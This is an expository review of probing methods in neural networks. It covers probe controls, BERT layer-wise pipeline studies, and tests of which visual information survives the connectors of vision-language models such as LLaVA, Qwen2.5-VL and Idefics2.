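Finally, Theodoridis and colleagues tested only the presence and count probes, without retraining them, on real street scenes from nuScenes, a driving dataset. For pedestrians at about 5 metres, the presence probes were right on 82% to 98% of 168 images, and the count probes on 62% to 90% of 52 images. This is good evidence that these probes had not just learned a quirk of the simulator. The dataset's annotations would also have supported a test of the pedestrian's walking direction, but the researchers left it out because the direction probes had already done poorly in the simulator.

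### Comparing the probe with the answer

The last step is to ask the model the question directly. Theodoridis and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, asked for a single word and took the model's most probable token as its answer. For a fair comparison, they trained new probes on only the last token's vector at the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that vector. The table gives raw accuracy for the blinkers at 5 metres, where guessing would score 50%.

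| Model | Probe, end of encoder | Probe, last token | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 57.7% | 100.0% | 100% |
| InternVL3.5 | 53.9% | 99.9% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL | 52.8% | 99.9% | 100% |
| VST, supervised | 55.7% | 98.1% | 58% |
| VST, reinforcement learning | 55.9% | 99.7% | 81% |
| DriveFusionQA | 55.2% | 89.2% | 50% |

A linear probe could read the correct side almost perfectly from the vector that InternVL3.5 uses to answer, yet the model's answers were no better than chance. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure, because the last layer encodes the property but the model answers incorrectly. They call it a perceptual failure when the property is not linearly decodable at the last layer. A linear test is appropriate at that layer because only the linear output layer follows it.

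The word "perceptual" can mislead, though, because it also covers cases where a pedestrian's direction is decodable in the encoder but no longer decodable at the last layer. The suggested remedy, a better vision encoder, would not obviously help in those cases. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* uses "perceptual" only for information that the encoder failed to represent, and "extraction" for information that the language model failed to read.

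The gap between probe and answer also depends on how the question is asked. When Theodoridis and colleagues left the possible answers out of the prompt and compared the probabilities of the answer words, Ovis2.5's score on the blinkers fell from 100% to 50%. Some of the failures may occur because a model spreads its probability over "no", "none" and "neither", so "yes" scores highest even though the negative answers are more probable in total. To test this, they trained a small classifier on the model's scores for all of its roughly 150,000 vocabulary entries, with a penalty that made it use only a few of them. The classifier often closed most of the gap by using words close in meaning to the answers. In other cases it found nothing useful or relied on unrelated tokens, so split probability explains only part of the problem.

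### Random labels

A probe can also score well because it is powerful enough to learn the task by itself. Most controls for this come from language research. Theodoridis and colleagues ran none of the four standard ones: random labels, description length, untrained models and nonlinear probes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined

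selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe got 97.2% of real parts of speech right and 71.2% of random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

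The control can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word is easier to identify from the first layer and that the probe uses this.

Random-label controls need care with images. Words recur in the test data, so a probe can use the labels it memorised in training. If every image has its own random label, no probe can predict the labels of new images, however powerful it is. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports a control of this kind for probes that distinguish a model's states with and without a real image. With random labels, probe accuracy did not exceed 0.53 at any layer of any model, while probes trained on the real labels peaked at 0.99 or more. This result rules out a leak between training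 and test data, but it does not measure memorisation as the word-level control does.

A better control assigns the random labels according to a feature that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the possibility that probes might succeed by detecting a state's position in a chain of reasoning. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. In the driving scenes, weather could be the recurring feature. But each contrast set already has the same weather in every class, and the test town is new, so the missing control matters less here than it would with ordinary photographs.

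Low selectivity does not always mean a bad probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompted language model learned random tags with 74.48% accuracy. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a pretrained representation may itself help with learning random labels, so the control score does not measure the probe alone.

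### Description length

Accuracy does not reflect how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has only the hidden states. In their online version, sender and receiver train identical probes as the labels arrive. The first t₁ labels go at full cost. Each later block costs less if the probe trained on the earlier blocks predicts it well:

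L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(next block of labels | its hidden states)

K is the number of possible labels, and θᵢ is the probe after it has trained on the first i blocks. The code is short when the probe learns the property from a few examples. Another version counts the bits needed to describe the probe itself, and the two versions gave largely the same results.

A two-layer probe on ELMo's word vectors, below its first layer, predicted randomly assigned part-of-speech labels more accurately (96.3%) than real ones (93.7%). Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the vectors encode the random labels better. Description length, measured with an online code, gave the expected order, with 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones (shorter is better). Across ten probe settings, accuracy gave the wrong order in eight and description length in none.

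Theodoridis and colleagues report accuracy only after training on all the images. They could compute the online code from the states they recorded by retraining the same probes on growing subsets of the images. This would distinguish a property that a probe learns from twenty images from one that takes several hundred.

### Untrained models

A network with random weights can transform its input in useful ways, so training accounts only for the difference between the probe scores of the trained and untrained networks. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before the network was trained. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors and randomised everything above them. A part-of-speech probe on the first layer reached 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained model.

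This comparison would be most informative for the left-right pooling, which keeps the two sides of the image separate regardless of what the encoder does. If an untrained encoder also scored 85% on the blinkers, the result would show little more than that one side of the image has brighter pixels. For presence, the chance-level scores in the first encoder layers partly replace this comparison, because they show that features close to the raw pixels are not enough.

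### Linear probes against small networks

Alain and Bengio put off using multi-layer probes because training a linear probe is a convex problem. Training can't get stuck in an inferior local optimum, so differences between layers are less likely to come from unlucky training. But a linear probe misses anything encoded nonlinearly. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word in a sentence depends on which, a bilinear probe (linear in each of the two words' vectors) reached 89.0% accuracy and a small network reached 92.3%. The network also did better on the control task, 93.0% against 82.4%, so its extra accuracy in probing ELMo could come from ELMo or from the network's greater capacity.

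Running both a linear and a nonlinear probe is most useful when the linear score is low. *Refit the Probe* (2026), a study of models trained on synthetic sequence tasks, repeated an analysis in which a linear probe had scored only 0.560. A probe with one hidden layer scored 0.525, so the linear probe probably did not miss a moderately complex signal.

Theodoridis and colleagues used only linear probes, which they list as a limitation. Their results leave open whether the encoder represents the pedestrian's direction, because it may do so in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

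## Probes in language systems

Researchers probed text models layer by layer before they did the same with composed vision-language models. The best-known of these studies, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), compared BERT with older language software that worked as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, another worked out the grammar, and later programs determined who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same person. The study tested whether BERT's layers follow the same order, although nobody had trained BERT to do so.

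### Edge probing and the pipeline

Edge probing puts many linguistic tasks into one format so their scores can be compared. The probe receives the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence, called spans, and predicts a label. For part of speech, the span is a single word. For coreference, there are two spans, such as "the hurt man" and "him", and the label is whether they refer to the same person. The probe has no access to the rest of the sentence, so any context it uses must already be in the vectors BERT computed for the spans.

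Tenney and colleagues ran eight such tasks on BERT, whose parameters they kept fixed. They did not probe one layer at a time. Each probe received a weighted mix of all the layers, and training set the weights together with the probe:

h(i) = γ · Σ_l s(l) · h(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector for token i at layer l, the weights s(l) are positive and sum to one, and γ is a scaling factor. The "centre of gravity" of a task is the average layer number, weighted by s(l): Σ_l l · s(l). The larger BERT model has 24 layers above its word vectors, which count as layer 0. Equal weights would give a centre of gravity of 12, and all the weight on layer 20 would give 20.

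Their second measure used a series of probes. The first received only layer 0, the next received layers 0 and 1, and so on. The improvement from adding layer l is

Δ(l) = score(l) − score(l − 1)

and the "expected layer" is Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l), with both sums starting at layer 1. It approximates the layer at which the probe first gets an example right, leaving out examples that it already gets right from the word vectors.

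Tenney and colleagues found the order of the classical pipeline by both measures. Parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference. But the two measures gave different depths for many tasks, with the largest improvements in layers 1 to 7 and the mixing weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attributed the early improvements to shallow cues that are enough for easy examples. Even at layer 0, the probe labelled 89% of parts of speech correctly.

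The order also held only on average. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classified "toronto" as a place. According to Tenney and colleagues' poster, by layer 2 or 3 they identified it as the thing being smoked, and over layers 3 to 7 the classification changed from place to organisation (the sports team). The probes therefore identified the word's role, supposedly a later stage of the pipeline, before they corrected its classification, an earlier stage.

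### Challenges to the pipeline

*Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) replaced visual inspection of these results with statistical tests. Across all eight tasks, the correlation between centre of gravity and pipeline order was weak (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). This counts less against the order that Tenney and colleagues claimed because that order left out two of the eight tasks. The mixing weights for those two were nearly uniform, which puts their centre of gravity close to 12 whatever their place in the pipeline.

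The expected layer correlated strongly with pipeline order (r = 0.933), but Niu and colleagues argued that this measure mixes depth with spread. A task's expected layer is 1 if all its improvements come in the first layer and 12.5 if they are spread evenly over 24 layers, so a high value can simply mean that the improvements are spread out. Tasks later in the pipeline did have less concentrated improvements (r = −0.869), and the semantic tasks had the most spread-out improvements of all. The data would fit equally well if all kinds of information ran in parallel through all the layers and semantic information were distributed more evenly.

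Niu and colleagues also reanalysed published probe scores on ten other tasks, using a rank correlation in which 1 is a perfect match with the pipeline. The correlation was 0.596 across all ten tasks, but 0.269 without the two "surface" tasks, which were to predict a sentence's length and which words it contained. Probes for the surface tasks scored best in low layers, while the best layers for syntactic and semantic tasks overlapped. Such rankings can rest on tiny differences in score. For example, the verb tense probe scored almost the same at layers 6 and 11, and its scores differed by at most 0.3 percentage points between the middle and top of the network.

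They then built their own probe, GridLoc, which learns separate weights for layers and for token positions in each sentence. They trained it from 20 random starting points and recorded 30 rounds of training for each. The layer with the most weight varied between sentences and between starting points, but the weights on token positions were much more stable. The probe put its weight on the verb to predict tense, and on the subject noun to predict whether the subject was singular or plural. Different types of words were most useful at different layers, even within a single task. In a task about the depth of a sentence's syntax tree, the probe used prepositions mostly at low layers (3.2 on average) and nouns mostly at middle layers (7.3).

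A probe's best layer may also differ from the layer at which information first becomes available, because later layers can preserve what earlier layers computed. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured the gain from each layer relative to the one before it:

gain(l) = accuracy([h(l); h(l − 1)]) − accuracy(h(l − 1))

In one test, they compared words used as their most frequent part of speech with words used as a less frequent one, such as "book" as a verb. They expected the less frequent uses to need more context and therefore deeper layers. Averaged over BERT models for seven languages, probe accuracy peaked later for the less frequent uses, at layer 6.1 compared with 3.6. But their largest gain in accuracy came earlier, at layer 1.3 compared with 2.1. For both kinds of word, the first three layers accounted for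 about 76% of the total gain. The expected order held for only one of the two pairs of tasks, and the order varied between the seven models.

### What survives in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, extended this kind of probing to 25 models, including several with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict a word's dictionary form (for example, "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (for example, past tense). Linear probes predicted the dictionary form with 80% to 100% accuracy in the first layers, but accuracy fell in deeper layers, from 90% to 30% in one model. Accuracy for inflection stayed at about 90% to 100% at every layer of most models, so these results do not suggest that inflection is processed at a particular depth.

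The decline for the dictionary form was smaller with a two-layer probe than with a linear one, so the later layers still contained some of the information in a form that a linear probe could not read. Li and Subramani also ran Hewitt and Liang's random-label control. The two properties they probed belong to individual words, so the study does not test the later stages of the pipeline.

Evidence that language models process syntax before meaning is more mixed. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes this order as an emerging consensus and partially confirms it by analysing the geometry of the hidden states. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) also uses geometry instead of a trained probe. In the early layers, one group of tokens with distinctive "repelling" vectors consists overwhelmingly of function words, such as articles and prepositions. The correlation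 between this geometric property and a token's syntactic type reaches 0.8. The paper connects this to the syntactic stage of processing, but sorting function words from other words is much simpler than parsing a sentence.

A systematic review, *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), places syntax in somewhat later layers. Of 147 probing studies, 85% recovered syntactic information from a model's states, though this share may be inflated if failed attempts are published less often. The studies most often identified the middle layers as the best place to find it. They usually described the signal as strongest in these layers but not confined to them, and they differed over where the middle layers end and the upper layers begin.

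Attempts to locate boundaries between the stages give very different results between models. *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes for seven properties, from part of speech to a sentence's position in a text, to estimate where one level of processing gives way to the next. The confidence intervals for the boundaries were close to zero layers wide in Qwen1.5-14B but 59 to 60 layers wide in Llama-3-70B, about three quarters of the network. The paper interprets the wide intervals as a very gradual transition. Because a confidence interval measures uncertainty about an estimate, they also mean that the method did not locate a boundary in Llama-3-70B.

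The best-supported claim in the 2019 account is that information about individual words is available in the early layers. Syntax is often easiest to read in the middle layers. The evidence that syntax and meaning occupy separate layers is much weaker, and none of these experiments shows that a model uses the information in the order in which probes can read it.

### Joints between language models

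Each of these studies looked for information within a single network. Language systems can also consist of several connected parts, but none of the studies set out to compare probes on the two sides of a connection. How to design such a comparison depends on how the parts connect.

In an encoder-decoder translation system, the encoder reads the source sentence and the decoder writes the translation one token at a time. Cross-attention can pass information from the encoder to every decoder layer at each new token, but the decoder also receives the tokens it has already written. If an English sentence contains "the cats" and the French translation so far is "les", a probe for grammatical number on the decoder's next state could detect the plural from "les" without any new information from the encoder. Testing what passes from the encoder to the decoder would require comparing cases where the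 translation so far is the same but the source sentence differs.

A speech encoder joined to a language model is closer to LLaVA. The encoder produces a vector for each short stretch of sound, and a connector passes these vectors, or a shortened sequence of them, to the language model. A useful contrast set would contain recordings of the same words spoken as a question and as a statement. Probes before and after the connector could then test whether tone of voice is still readable. If the system instead converts the speech to a transcript without punctuation, the two recordings produce identical text, so no later model could tell them apart.

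CALM, short for Composition to Augment Language Models, joins two language models without changing the parameters of either. Both read the same input. At selected layers, a trained linear map P converts the hidden states of a helper model A to the width of the main model B, and cross-attention adds information from them to B's states:

new h_B = h_B + attention(queries from h_B; keys and values from P h_A)

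If a probe finds a property in the new state, that property may not have come from A, because B has processed the same text. A fairer test would use Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing to compare a probe on h_B alone with a probe on both h_B and the attention output.

### Model stitching and probe transfer

Model stitching joins two networks to compare what they have learned. A researcher runs the early layers of network A, passes their output through a linear map, and feeds the result into the later layers of network B. Only the map is trained. If the combined network still performs B's task well, a linear map is enough to convert what A computed into a form that B's later layers can use.

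One can also use the map S to test whether a probe trained on B works on A. As with the first LLaVA's single-matrix connector, a linear probe applied after S is equivalent to a linear probe on A, so it cannot do better than the best linear probe trained directly on A. If it does nearly as well, S has carried over the property without using any labelled examples from A. This holds only if S was trained on general text, for example to predict B's states from A's. If S was trained on the probing task's labels, it may have learned the task itself.

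Interventions transfer in the opposite direction. If adding a vector v to A's hidden states makes A's output more polite, the corresponding vector in B is S v. A researcher can add S v to B's states and check whether B's output also becomes more polite, using random vectors of the same length as a control. This tests more than a transferred probe does, because B's later layers have to respond to the vector.

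Two language models often split the same text into different tokens, so the researcher also needs a rule for matching positions, such as using the last token of each word. Even with such a rule, failure is hard to interpret, because the property may be missing from A or its format may differ in a way that a linear map cannot correct.

A probe can be transferred between layers of the same model without a map, because all the layers have vectors of the same length. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (2026) describes a single probe trained on layers 20 to 31 of a language model and tested on each of layers 0 to 19, using Greek sentences with different word orders. Separate probes for each layer distinguished the sentence types above chance from the early layers onward, did best in the middle layers and declined towards chance at the end. The transferred probe instead tests whether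 the early layers use the same format as the late ones. If it failed on a layer where that layer's own probe succeeded, the information would be present but in a different format.

### Visual structure in text

Vision-language training often changes the language model as well as the connector. In *A Failure of Imagination*, Singh, He and Linzen (2026) tested whether this change also helps when the input contains no image. They wrote short programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums line by line, and asked models to count each kind of shape from the code, a task that would be easy for someone who saw the drawing. The lines were in random order, so the four sides of a shape could be far apart in the text.

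Singh and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL with the text-only Qwen2.5, and Pixtral with the text-only Mistral Nemo. The vision-language models did well when given the image, but with only the code they did about as badly as the text-only models, with or without worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left LLaVA out of the rest of the study because it got only 6% right even with the image.

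Two kinds of probe then compared the models' hidden states as they processed the code. A linear probe used the average state at a layer to predict the number of rectangles or trapeziums, from zero to eight. The other probe resembles stitching, but with a trained linear map on each side. One map was applied to the language model's average state, and the other to a vector for the drawing from DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. Both maps projected into a shared space, where matching code and drawings were meant to be close together. The score was how often the nearest of 256 candidate vectors was the correct match, so chance accuracy was 1 in 256.

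On both tests, the vision-trained models generally did no better than their text-only counterparts. All the probes did better than chance, and they did best in the middle layers. The matching test gave the same pattern with a second image encoder, and with ordinary photographs and captions in place of the code and drawings.

As a control, Singh and colleagues retrained the probes on the states of randomly initialised language models. These probes did significantly worse, so the trained models' scores reflect something learned in training, though not necessarily anything visual. Each shape takes four lines of code, so the length of the program reveals the total number of shapes. The total is equally likely to be anything from one to eight, and each shape is equally likely to be of either kind. A probe that could read only the total could therefore predict the number of rectangles correctly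 about 37% of the time, against 25% for always answering "one". Trained models may represent the total more clearly than random ones do. Singh and colleagues found that the models were much better at counting all the shapes than at counting each kind.

This possibility weakens the claim that either model represents the drawing, but it does not explain why vision training failed to help. A further experiment suggests that the probes could have detected an improvement. Singh and colleagues made a copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and trained it to reproduce, from the code alone, the hidden states that the original computed from the image. The training minimised

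loss = average over layers of ‖ĥ_copy(code) − ĥ_original(image)‖²

where ĥ is the hidden state just before the answer, scaled to length one. No linear map was needed because the copy started with the same parameters as the original. Its training included neither the counting question nor the correct counts.

The copy usually counted shapes from code better than both the original and the text-only model. The improvement extended to drawings with up to eight shapes, although the training examples had at most four. It was modest when the prompt included worked examples. Both kinds of probe also scored higher on the copy, but Singh and colleagues acknowledge that some of that increase may come simply from training on the same kind of programs.

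## What reaches the language model from the image

A language model can use only the visual information that survives both the encoder and the connector. Li and colleagues compared the vectors before and after the connector in LLaVA (which keeps one vector per patch), Qwen2.5-VL (which merges patches in groups of four) and Idefics2 (which uses a resampler). They measured whether similar images stay similar after the connector, and whether a trained network can reconstruct the original vectors from the connector's output. Neither measure tests for a particular property, such as the colour of a car.

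### Overlap of nearest neighbours

The first measure represents each image in a collection by the average of its patch vectors and finds the k other images with the closest averages. It does this once with the encoder's output and once with the connector's output. For an image x, the overlap ratio is

R(x, k) = |N_E(x, k) ∩ N_C(x, k)| / k

where N_E(x, k) is the set of k nearest neighbours before the connector and N_C(x, k) is the set after it. The average over a collection I is

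R̄(k) = (1/|I|) Σ_{x in I} R(x, k)

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of a yellow car before the connector are a taxi, a school bus and a yellow van. After the connector, they are the taxi, the yellow van and a red car. Two of the three are the same, so the overlap ratio is 0.67. If the two rankings were unrelated, the overlap ratio for the top 100 neighbours in a collection of 10,000 images would be about 0.01.

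Li and colleagues computed the ratio for 10, 50 and 100 neighbours on three collections of images. It was around 0.5 for LLaVA and Idefics2, and the highest value was 0.616, for LLaVA with 100 neighbours. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the neighbours changed. The paper's headline figure of 40% to 60% changed neighbours therefore applies to LLaVA and Idefics2 but not to Qwen2.5-VL.

If a change in an image's nearest neighbours meant that information was lost, Qwen2.5-VL's connector should harm image retrieval the most. Li and colleagues tested this on photographs of 200 bird species. They measured recall at 5, which is the share of photographs for which at least one of the five nearest neighbours shows the same species.

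| Model | Overlap of 100 neighbours | Recall at 5, before connector | Recall at 5, after connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.40 | 21.82% | 17.22% |
| Idefics2 | 0.39 | 30.81% | 25.28% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.08 | 11.74% | 26.44% |

Relative to its starting value, recall fell by 21% in LLaVA and 18% in Idefics2. (The paper's text gives 41.4% for LLaVA, which does not match its table.) In Qwen2.5-VL, recall more than doubled. By the data-processing inequality, the connector cannot have added information about the species, so it must have made existing information easier to find by distance. Li and colleagues suspect this happened because Qwen2.5-VL's developers kept training the encoder with the rest of the model, whereas LLaVA's encoder stayed frozen. Merging patches may also have helped.

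But much of the improvement depends on how one measures distance. The table uses Euclidean distance. When Li and colleagues ranked the images by inner product instead, Qwen2.5-VL's recall rose only from 24.23% before the connector to 26.70% after it. The encoder's vectors already contained plenty of information about the species, but Euclidean distance was a poor way to retrieve it.

Within each model, images that kept more of their neighbours tended to have better retrieval. The correlation, computed using the vectors after the connector, was weak, at 0.11 for both LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL and 0.28 for Idefics2.

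### Changed geometry without lost information

A connector can change every image's nearest neighbour without losing any information. Suppose that two numbers represent each image, with a query image at (0, 0), image A at (1, 3) and image B at (2, 1). B is closer to the query, at a distance of 2.2 compared with 3.2 for A. If the connector triples the first number, A moves to (3, 3) and B to (6, 1), so A is now closer, at 4.2 compared with 6.1. The overlap between the query's nearest neighbour before and after the connector is zero, but dividing the first number by three restores the original vectors. A linear probe could do equally well before or after this connector by adjusting one weight.

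The overlap can also stay high when the connector loses information. In Theodoridis and colleagues' driving scenes, the lit blinker covers so few patches that it barely affects the average vector. A connector could erase the information about the blinker, and nearly every image would still have the same neighbours.

The result also depends on how the researcher represents an image. For LLaVA, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with the full grid of vectors instead of their average. They considered the differences minimal, but the overlap for 10 neighbours was 0.55 with averages and 0.38 with normalised full grids.

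### Reconstructing the encoder's vectors

The second measure works patch by patch. Li and colleagues trained a network f to predict the encoder's vectors from the connector's output. With E for the encoder and C for the connector, the loss for the patch in row i and column j of image x is

loss(x, i, j) = ‖E(x)_(i,j) − f(C(E(x)))_(i,j)‖²

Training minimises the sum of this loss over all patches and images. The researchers gave f more parameters than the connector so that f would not be a bottleneck. On test photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, the average loss was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL.

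A successful reconstruction is good evidence that information survived, because f gets no other information about the image. LLaVA's low loss means that most of the variation in its encoder's vectors can still be recovered after the connector, which is plausible because the connector gives each vector four times as many dimensions. But the average loss can be low even when a small detail is missing, because a patch of sky counts as much as the only patch that shows a blinker.

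A failed reconstruction is harder to interpret, because either the connector discarded the information or f did not learn to recover it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate these explanations. For Qwen2.5-VL, the second must be at least part of the answer. Its loss is 1.069 on all five datasets for which the paper reports it. They standardised the vectors before training, so if the loss is an average over the standardised numbers, always predicting the mean would give a loss of about 1. So f seems to have learned almost nothing about individual images. Yet the same connector output retrieves bird species slightly better than Idefics2's does, and any information about the species must have come through the encoder's vectors, so f failed to recover information that was present in the connector output.

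The reconstruction loss also depends on the type of network used. Li and colleagues used a three-layer network for LLaVA but transformers for the other two models, where the network has to convert a shorter sequence back into 576 vectors. When they tried a transformer on LLaVA, its loss on one set of photographs was 0.237, compared with 0.050 for the three-layer network. Some of the difference between LLaVA and the other models could therefore come from the reconstruction method.

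Connectors that compress probably still lose some information. Qwen2.5-VL's merger converts four vectors with 5,120 numbers in total into one vector of 3,584. Idefics2's resampler outputs about 40% as many numbers as it receives. Neither can preserve every possible grid of vectors in practice, but representing real images may not take all those numbers, because neighbouring patches often look alike.

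Li and colleagues also tested whether reconstruction loss predicts the models' mistakes. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people. In Idefics2, captions scored 40.84 for the quarter of COCO images with the highest loss and 66.13 for the quarter with the lowest. The gap was smaller in LLaVA (73.98 and 86.96), and in Qwen2.5-VL loss did not correlate with caption quality for individual images.

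Another test used photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, with the part containing the answer marked. LLaVA was less accurate when the loss was high in those patches, but not when it was high elsewhere. In one photograph of a row of numbers, LLaVA gave the fifth number as "18" instead of "8", and several patches showing that number were among the ten with the highest loss. This is consistent with the connector blurring the digit, but small print may be hard to reconstruct and also hard for the language model to read, so the correlation does not show that the connector caused the error.

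### Probes for depth, position and counts

A probe has to recover only one property, so it can succeed where a full reconstruction fails. In *CueClash*, Dan (2026) trained linear probes to predict each object's distance in rendered scenes of coloured cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a flat ground. For each object, the probe received the average of the visual tokens that covered it. Dan selected these tokens using exact object outlines that the rendering program provides but the model does not receive.

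At the connector's output in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the probe predicted depth with an R² of 0.86. R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity the predictions explain, and is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. Depth is therefore linearly decodable before the language model's first layer.

However, the probe may have relied on where an object appears in the picture. On flat ground seen from above, more distant objects appear higher in the frame, and the correlation between depth and vertical position in these scenes has a magnitude of 0.94. When Dan gave the same kind of probe only the rectangle around each object's visible part, with no vectors from the model, it also reached 0.86. The visual tokens evidently carry enough information to work out depth in such scenes, but the result does not show that they represent depth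 separately from position and size in the picture.

In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, the same probe reached an R² of only 0.61. Dan notes that this fits an earlier report of spatial information being lost at the connector of a model of that size. But Dan did not probe the encoder's output, so the weakness could have arisen in the encoder. The two models have different encoders, and *Grid2Matrix* (2026) reports slightly worse spatial probe results for the larger encoder, used in the 8-billion-parameter model, than for the smaller one. That difference may not account for the whole gap between Dan's results for the two models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, R² rose to 0.89 at layer 28 of the language model, but the missing information could have arrived through Qwen3-VL's extra routes from the encoder.

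*Grid2Matrix* also compares the original encoders with the versions inside the finished models. Qwen3-VL's encoder had trouble with the same parts of the image before and after joint training, but the pattern of errors in InternVL3.5's encoder shifted noticeably. Probe results for a standalone encoder may therefore carry over to one finished model but not another.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes swapping parts of the encoder's output on images of coloured squares and observing how the model's answer changed. The answers suggested that the encoder's vectors convey both a square's absolute position and its place in the order of squares. The exception was a Gemma model, whose answer did not change after the swap when the squares were arranged vertically.

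Exact counts are harder to recover than position. In 2026, researchers tested 14 frozen vision encoders on rendered objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each object shown from two opposite sides. Probes on averaged patch vectors recovered overall quantities, such as the number of blocks and the number of different colours. But for every encoder, the probes got the number of blocks of each colour entirely right for at most 3.5% of the objects.

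Those probes had only 100 objects to work with. The researchers then trained a probe that could attend to selected patches, using 800 other objects, and tested it on the original 100. It recovered all the counts for 61.7% of the objects from the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B and for 65.0% from the connector's output, although the model itself answered correctly for only 3.0%. For this property, there is no sign that the connector made information harder to read. The probes' scores were still rising as the training set grew from 200 to 800 objects, so the vectors probably contain more information than these probes recovered.

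### Spatial detail in resamplers

Spatial detail is a harder test for resamplers because they do not keep the grid of patches. Pantazopoulos, Suglia and colleagues (*Lost in Space*, 2024) probed the Q-Former, a resampler whose learned queries also take in the accompanying text. They tested the versions in two early vision-language models, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, and gave a linear probe all the output vectors concatenated, so that no information was lost to averaging.

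The researchers tested the probe on three tasks: finding the region of a photograph that matched a phrase, classifying a caption about the spatial relation between two objects as true or false, and, more simply, classifying a statement that an object was in a given cell of a three-by-three grid as true or false. Chance accuracy was 50% on both true-or-false tasks. The researchers ran each test once with the Q-Former frozen and once with it trained together with the probe.

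| Task | BLIP-2, frozen | BLIP-2, trained | InstructBLIP, frozen | InstructBLIP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the region | 30.3% | 71.7% | 19.9% | 69.3% |
| Judge a spatial relation | 65.0% | 80.5% | 55.7% | 77.0% |
| Judge a grid position | 69.5% | 81.4% | 63.1% | 80.9% |

The frozen Q-Formers did poorly even on the grid task, on which people scored 92%. Using a four-layer probe instead of a one-layer probe raised BLIP-2's grid accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. InstructBLIP's scores rose more, but Pantazopoulos and colleagues suspect that the larger probe was learning to do the task itself. On spatial relations, the Q-Former's earlier layers did no better than its last layer, so there is no sign that it extracted the information and then discarded it.

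Training the Q-Former on the tasks raised every score, which shows that its small set of output vectors can hold spatial detail. The Q-Former receives the image only through the encoder's output, so if the encoder stayed fixed during this training, as the paper's description implies, that output must already have contained much of the spatial information. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attribute the earlier, lower scores to the Q-Former's original training, which rewarded matching images with captions and did not require it to locate objects.

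The frozen BLIP-2 model did better on categories whose objects were large and near the centre of the image. Pantazopoulos and colleagues infer that the Q-Former summarises the most central things in an image and neglects the rest. The frozen model did worst on directional relations, at 42%, but training raised this to 75%.

These results may not describe newer resamplers, or even the finished BLIP-2. Pantazopoulos and colleagues tested a Q-Former from the first stage of BLIP-2's training, before it was connected to a language model. They excluded designs that combine text and image only later, because the probe would then have had to combine them itself. Idefics2 has such a design, so they didn't test it, and its losses on bird retrieval and reconstruction don't show whether it preserves location.

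### Differences by connector and property

The evidence covers different properties for each kind of connector, as the table shows. "Untested" refers to these experiments only.

| Connector | Recoverable from its output | Degraded or hard to recover | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's per-patch network | Most of the variation in each patch vector | Bird species, by distance between averages | Depth, exact counts |
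| Qwen models' connectors | Bird species, depth in simple scenes, block counts by colour | Depth in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, for unclear reasons | Small print |
| Q-Former resamplers | Some grid positions and spatial relations | Exact regions, directional relations | Depth, exact counts |
| Idefics2's resampler | Bird species, less well than before it | Individual patch vectors | Object location, exact counts |

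Position and counts can pass through a connector that merges patches, so compression alone does not explain why a model gets them wrong. The evidence for a bottleneck is strongest for the frozen Q-Formers, because even nonlinear probes recovered little location information from their outputs. The drop in orientation scores at InternVL3.5's connector is weaker evidence, because it comes from linear probes of pooled vectors.

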